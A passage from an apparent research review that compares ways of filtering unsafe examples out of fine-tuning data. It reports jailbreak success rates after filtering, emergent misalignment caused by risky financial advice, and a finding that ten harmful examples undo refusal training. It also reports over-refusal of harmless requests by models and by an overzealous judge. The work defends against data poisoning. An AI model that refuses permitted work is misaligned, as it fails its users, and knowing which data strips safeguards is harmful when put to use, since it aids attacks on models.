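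| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% ± 2.4 | 63.8% ± 2.7 | 73.5% ± 0.8 | 66.5% ± 1.3 |

All these models refuse many harmless requests, whatever their training data. Training on SafeTulu instead of the full set hardly changed this refusal rate, so its lower ASRs don't come from a general reluctance to answer. The small Llama's refusal rate was 5.5 points higher with SafeTulu than with random removal, a difference of a little over three standard errors.

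The judge did worse, raising the larger Llama's over-refusal almost ten points above the level after random removal. A judge that penalises any mention of weapons or crime will delete helpful answers to alarming-sounding questions, which teach a model when not to refuse.

### DATE-LM's small removals

The benchmark *DATE-LM* comes closer to the filter's original task, finding a few planted examples in a large harmless set. After the detection tests, *DATE-LM* removed the 30 examples each detector had ranked highest and retrained the model. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

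| Model and source | Full set | Hidden-state similarity | GradSafe | WildGuard | LESS | Harmless data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, ToxicChat | 9.3% | 8.7% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Pythia 1B, XSTest-Response | 74.0% | 60.0% | 64.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% | 62.0% |
| Pythia 1B, JailbreakBench | 38.7% | 45.3% | 44.7% | 48.0% | 42.0% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ToxicChat | 17.3% | 12.7% | 14.0% | 17.3% | 10.0% | 11.3% |
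| Llama 3.2 1B, XSTest-Response | 68.0% | 60.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, JailbreakBench | 52.7% | 54.0% | 48.0% | 49.3% | 47.3% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ToxicChat | 40.7% | 29.3% | 30.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest-Response | 86.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 86.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JailbreakBench | 60.0% | 74.0% | 70.0% | 58.7% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

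LESS, the gradient method, has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the four filters in every row. Averaged over all nine rows, models trained on LESS-filtered data comply with 40.7% of the prompts, compared with 49.6% for the unfiltered models and 40.1% for models trained only on harmless data. Taken at face value, these averages mean that removing 30 well-chosen examples reversed nearly all of the increase in compliance, although at least 36 unsafe examples stayed in each set.

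Several other figures in the table make that hard to accept. With Pythia on JailbreakBench, every filter appears to have made the model less safe than no filtering. With the larger Llama on JailbreakBench, hidden-state similarity had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, so the 30 examples it removed were nearly all unsafe, yet the ASR rose from 60% to 74%. Deleting harmful data is unlikely to have caused that increase. A more plausible explanation is that two training runs can differ by about 14 points. *DATE-LM* does not average out such differences, because it averages over five sets of answers from one trained model rather than over several training runs.

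The test also appears to be very small. The XSTest-Response figures are all multiples of 2%, which fits ten prompts with five answers each, and the other figures fit thirty prompts. LESS, hidden-state similarity and, by the benchmark's description, GradSafe compared the training data with reference sets that also contained ten and thirty unsafe examples. The benchmark doesn't state which prompts it used for the test, but if it reused the reference examples, those three methods were looking for data similar to the test questions, an advantage that WildGuard didn't have.

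Even so, LESS came first in all nine comparisons, which is hard to attribute to luck, and finding more unsafe examples does not explain the result. On XSTest-Response with the larger Llama, WildGuard ranked the planted examples far better than LESS (an AUPRC of 0.930 against 0.615), but the retrained model complied with 86% of the prompts after WildGuard's removals and 72% after LESS's. On JailbreakBench with Pythia, both methods ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly and so removed about 30 of the 70, but not necessarily the same ones. Perhaps LESS picks the unsafe examples that do the most damage on these prompts, as Pan and colleagues suggested for DABUF.

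The retraining used only the sets without safe demonstrations. Adding safe demonstrations had roughly halved LESS's detection score on the larger Llama, because LESS ranked many refusals as unsafe. LESS may therefore not keep its lead on data that contain refusals.

### Bad financial advice

In their Alignment Forum post *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), Rosser and Lee found the opposite order when they retrained on their filtered mixture of risky financial advice and harmless conversations. Training on the whole mixture had caused emergent misalignment, meaning the model misbehaved on questions unrelated to finance. Each filter removed half of the 12,000 examples.

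| Filter | Bad examples left in the data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6,000 of 12,000 | 18.7% |
| Random removal | 2,981 of 6,000 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC (gradients) | 1,751 of 6,000 | 12.2% |
| Activation comparison | 1,942 of 6,000 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 of 6,000 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 of 6,000 | 0% |
| Perfect filter | 0 of 6,000 | 0% |

The evaluation used eight questions with 100 answers each. The gap between EK-FAC and random removal was small enough to be due to chance, but the probe and the judge clearly did better than both.

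The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, had an easy task because advice such as putting a pension into a single risky share is obviously bad, and the other half of the data was ordinary chat. It also had a better prompt than the one in the SafeTulu experiment. The prompt named the behaviour to be prevented and instructed the judge to disregard the topic and look for patterns in the responses, such as accepting a flawed premise without objection.

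A filter can also miss some bad examples and still pass this test. The judge left 163 in the data, nearly 3% of the set, and the model gave no misaligned answers. Refusals may be more fragile, since Qi and colleagues undid them by training on ten harmful examples and nothing else.

EK-FAC may not represent gradient methods very well, since plain cosine similarity between gradients beat it in *DATE-LM*'s detection tests with a small Llama model. Rosser and Lee didn't try LESS or SimpleLoRIF on the financial data.

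### Habits that filtering did not remove

Rosser and Lee then turned to ordinary data. They took the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 at the stage just before it learns to be an assistant and trained it on 25,000 examples from its developers' own fine-tuning set. They chose seven habits that appear after such training:

- using bold type
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks
- leaning liberal
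- taking positions friendly to the Chinese government
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

For each habit, the researchers removed the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest, then 25%, and compared the result with removing the same number at random. Refusal was the only habit that fell clearly further than with random removal. Removing the examples a probe ranked highest also appeared to reduce the ethical frameworks habit, but the resulting model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored low on every habit.

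In the refusal experiment, the researchers deleted examples that teach refusal, the opposite of what a jailbreak filter is meant to delete, and the model refused less. This is direct evidence of the harm a filter does when it mistakes refusals for unsafe examples, but it doesn't establish that deleting compliant examples would make a model refuse more.

Two further experiments support the idea that refusal depends on particular examples. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the seven habits but no increase in refusal. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of examples that the judge or probe had linked most strongly to refusal, refusals appeared.

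They offer two explanations for the other habits. Each habit may depend on faint traces spread through nearly all the data, so no small part of the data is responsible. Or the model may have learned the habits earlier, as parts of an assistant character, and almost any assistant-like training then brings out the whole character.

The researchers lean towards the second explanation, though neither has been decisively tested. Before fine-tuning, OLMo 3 had already been trained on maths, code and instructions, including Tulu 3 itself. Starting its answers with "Okay" was enough to move the model towards several of the habits, but not towards refusal. When the researchers started from an earlier version without that prior training, filtering worked somewhat better, especially for the habit of telling users that their feelings are valid.

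They also kept the training run small to save computing time, using about 1% of the developers' data and training only a set of added weights. The resulting model gave a usable assistant answer 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the developers' finished model and 14.5% for the model they started from. Some of the scores therefore measure how far the model had become an assistant, which a filter for one habit can't change much. Full training might produce habits that depend more on specific examples.

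### Why the results differ

How visible the harm is explains the broad pattern. The table leaves out the seven habits, most of which aren't harmful.

| Experiment | Bad data | Can a reader see the harm? | Share of the set | Best filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Direct harmful answers | Yes | 9% | GradShield, with Llama Guard close behind |
| Hu and colleagues | Identity-shift data | Hardly | 9% | GradShield |
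| Reddy and colleagues | Whatever weakens safety in Tulu 3 | Mostly not | Unknown | Gradient similarity |
| *DATE-LM* | Planted unsafe chats | Yes | Up to 1% | LESS, in a very small test |
| Rosser and Lee | Risky financial advice | Yes | 50% | Language-model judge |

A good guard model or judge removes most of the harm when a reader can see it in the text. Gradient filters did better on harmful data that looks innocent, where content filters have little evidence to use. *DATE-LM* is a doubtful exception to this pattern. The OLMo 2 case that Goodfire traced is a firmer exception, because a probe eventually beat both a judge and LESS even though the worst examples openly complied with crude requests.

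How concentrated the harm is affects the size of the benefit more than the order of the filters. In Hu and colleagues' files, 100 examples caused almost all the damage, so removing them restored the original model's behaviour. In Tulu 3, removing 188,000 examples lowered the small models' attack success rates by about a seventh to a fifth, and removing twice as many wiped out the gain in the one model tested. Either the damaging examples are spread widely through Tulu 3 or the filter finds only some of them, and the results don't show which.

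Kowal and colleagues provide some evidence that certain examples in a bad dataset do more harm than the rest. A model trained on their full insecure-code dataset had an "evil" score of roughly 1%, while one trained on only the most influential 10–20% scored around 10%. But half of the full dataset was harmless code, so leaving that out must account for some of the increase.

The effect of model size is less certain. GCG succeeded far less often against the 8-billion-parameter Llama than against the small models, which left less for SafeTulu to improve. Under ActorBreaker, the larger model was about as vulnerable as the others, and SafeTulu's lead over random removal was the widest of the four. Models of the same size can also respond very differently to the same training data. After Zhang and colleagues trained on unfiltered Alpaca, Llama 3 complied with 23.75% of the requests in one test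 and Llama 3.1 with 61.75%, although their rates before training were within two points of each other. With only one or two large models per study, nobody can tell whether a difference comes from size or from the particular model.
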